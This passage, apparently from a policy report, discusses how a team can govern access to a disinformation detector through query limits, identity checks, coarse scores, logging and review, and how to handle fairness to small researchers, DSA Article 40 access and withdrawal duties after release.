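A team keeps more control over a detector by running it on its own computers and letting others send queries than by handing out copies. It can see who uses the detector and change the rules later. The table lists six controls that the team can combine.

| Control | What it restricts | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | One person opening many accounts, or returning after a ban | Freelancers, exiles and small groups may lack the right documents |
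| Query limits | Repeated testing and the ranking of many accounts | A newsroom can run out of queries during a crisis |
| Coarse scores | Learning whether a small change to a post made a difference | Fact-checkers cannot put similar posts in order of priority |
| Delayed answers | Using each answer to prepare the next attempt | Answers may arrive too late for breaking news |
| Logging | Misuse that would otherwise leave no trace | The log reveals what journalists are investigating |
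| Review of unusual use | Misuse that stays within the other limits | Users may lose time or access when a reviewer misunderstands their work |

With a limit of 20 queries a day, an operator who wanted to test 1,000 versions of a post would need 50 days, while a newsroom that checks 15 posts a day would stay within the limit. If the team retrained the detector every 30 days, the operator would get at most 600 answers before it changed. Ranking 10,000 accounts at the same rate would take 500 days.

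With five false identities, the operator could finish the 1,000 tests in ten days, so a query limit depends on reliable identity checks. Delaying each answer by a day would limit the operator to 30 rounds between retrainings, however many identities they have, if they need each answer before writing the next version. A health agency could not accept that delay during an outbreak, so the team could delay only the scores for accounts, which are rarely urgent, and answer immediately about posts.

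Coarse scores make it harder for an operator to tell whether small changes to a post help it evade detection. If the detector reports "uncertain" for every score between 0.4 and 0.7, an operator who lowers a post's score from 0.62 to 0.55 sees no difference. But a short label is easier to quote out of context than a number. A politician who wants to discredit a true report would probably prefer "likely false" to 0.71. This misuse takes only one query, so the team should return the detector's error rate with each answer and prohibit users from citing a score as proof that a report is false.

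Logs let the team investigate such a case afterwards, but they are also sensitive. A government that obtained the log could learn which reporters were checking claims about a hospital, perhaps before they published. The delegated act requires secure environments to keep logs for as long as auditors need them. A team running a detector could follow the same principle by keeping full entries for 90 days and only monthly totals after that. It should also tell users what it records.

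Reviewing unusual use of a detector is like looking for rare operators on a platform, because most users are honest and a rule can flag more of them than actual misusers. Suppose 500 people use the detector and two misuse it. A rule that catches both but also flags 4% of the honest users would produce about 22 flags, 20 of them wrong. Many of those 20 could be fact-checkers, who often submit dozens of versions of the same rumour because rumours circulate in many versions. A reviewer should therefore ask users what they are doing before closing their accounts, unless there is clear evidence of harm.

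The team does not need all six controls for every output. The post score might need only an identity check, a moderate limit and a log. The account ranking would be safer if the team allowed no public queries and instead answered specific questions from health agencies, such as how many people a planned correction is likely to reach.

### Independent defenders and well-funded operators

Critics can reasonably object that restrictions hurt the wrong people. Independent researchers who follow the rules have to wait for permission, while a state-backed company can collect its own data, hire engineers and ignore a platform's terms of service. GoLaxy, for example, needed no university's approval to build its profiles.

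Independent researchers have lost much of their access. Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and what researchers can obtain. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that X now charges high fees and that TikTok's research interface is incomplete and buggy.

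Vetting also favours large institutions. Goanta and Iamnitchi recommend that applicants involve data protection officers, security specialists and lawyers from the start, but admit that few researchers have ready access to all of them. Their team included two computer scientists and a legal scholar and had experience from an official pilot project, but still failed. A small fact-checking group would find the process harder.

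Differences between countries can be even larger. A French state agency and a Canadian university group exposed parts of BlackCore's work with the Angolan government. One case is not enough to judge defensive capacity across Africa, but it shows how a government can buy skills that local journalists may have to seek abroad. Article 40 does little for those journalists because it covers risks in the EU.

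The objection is strongest for public posts and for detectors that add little to existing tools. Restricting these burdens defenders and barely slows a well-funded operator, so the team should make them as easy to obtain as it safely can. The objection is weaker for private relationship data and finished rankings. Even a capable operator cannot easily collect records of what each user saw, and amateurs or small firms often lack the data to build their own ranking. The people ranked also deserve protection from harassment, even if a foreign state could identify them without the ranking.

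Most of the losses that researchers describe came from platforms closing tools and raising prices for everyone, with no vetted alternative in place, rather than from controls against misuse. Article 40 looks slow and bureaucratic next to an open research interface, but it is an improvement on the access that researchers have had to private data in recent years, provided that regulators start approving requests and platforms comply.

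Whoever runs the controls can also take on more of the work and expense involved. A regulator or funder could pay for a shared secure environment, provide template documents and help small groups complete their applications. The university team could accept a reference from a recognised journalists' association instead of a university contract, and raise query limits during emergencies.

The team that reviews access requests should also check which applicants it approves. Suppose it approves 18 of 20 requests from large universities (90%) but only 3 of 12 from small newsrooms (25%). Some of the difference may reflect real security problems, but if most of the rejected newsrooms only lacked paperwork, the team should change its paperwork requirements.

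### Duties after release

A detector needs a named owner for as long as people can use it. The owner answers complaints, reviews the logs and has the authority to switch it off. Academic projects often depend on students who graduate and grants that end, so the team should also name a deputy and set aside money for this work. If nobody is willing to take over, the team should shut the detector down.

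People who never use the detector need a way to report misuse, because they may be the ones it harms. A doctor whose name appears on a leaked list, or a reporter whose article an official dismissed by citing a score, will have no login. A public contact address in the languages of the affected communities would serve them better than a form inside the tool. The team should acknowledge each report within a few days, investigate it, and publish yearly totals of reports and outcomes rather than details of individual cases, which could expose the people who complained.

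The DSA offers a useful model for withdrawing access. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the legal text, which lets a regulator investigate a vetted researcher on its own initiative or after a report from someone else. If the researcher no longer meets the conditions, the regulator must end the access after letting the researcher respond. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, also lists continuing checks on whether researchers keep to the terms.

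A team running a detector may need to act on a complaint before the accused user replies. If a ministry appears to be looking up its critics, waiting could put people in danger. The team could suspend the ministry's access immediately, ask for an explanation and make a final decision within two weeks. The ministry could still respond, and the suspension would limit the harm if the complaint turned out to be correct.

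Before anyone uses the detector, the team should write down the conditions for withdrawing the whole system. These might include a false-positive rate above an agreed limit in a regular test, repeated use against genuine speakers, or a leak that lets operators test posts in private. A leak is the most difficult case because closing the official service would not affect the leaked copy, but honest users would lose access. If the service still works well, the owner could keep it open, retrain the detector and warn any platform that uses a similar model.

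The team can shut down a service in minutes, but it can only ask people to delete a dataset they have downloaded. Every data-sharing agreement should therefore include an end date and require the recipient to confirm deletion. A recipient who needs more time can apply again, which lets the owner regularly ask what the data are for and who now has them. The delegated act also sets end dates, and platforms must tell the regulator within three working days when a researcher's access starts or stops.
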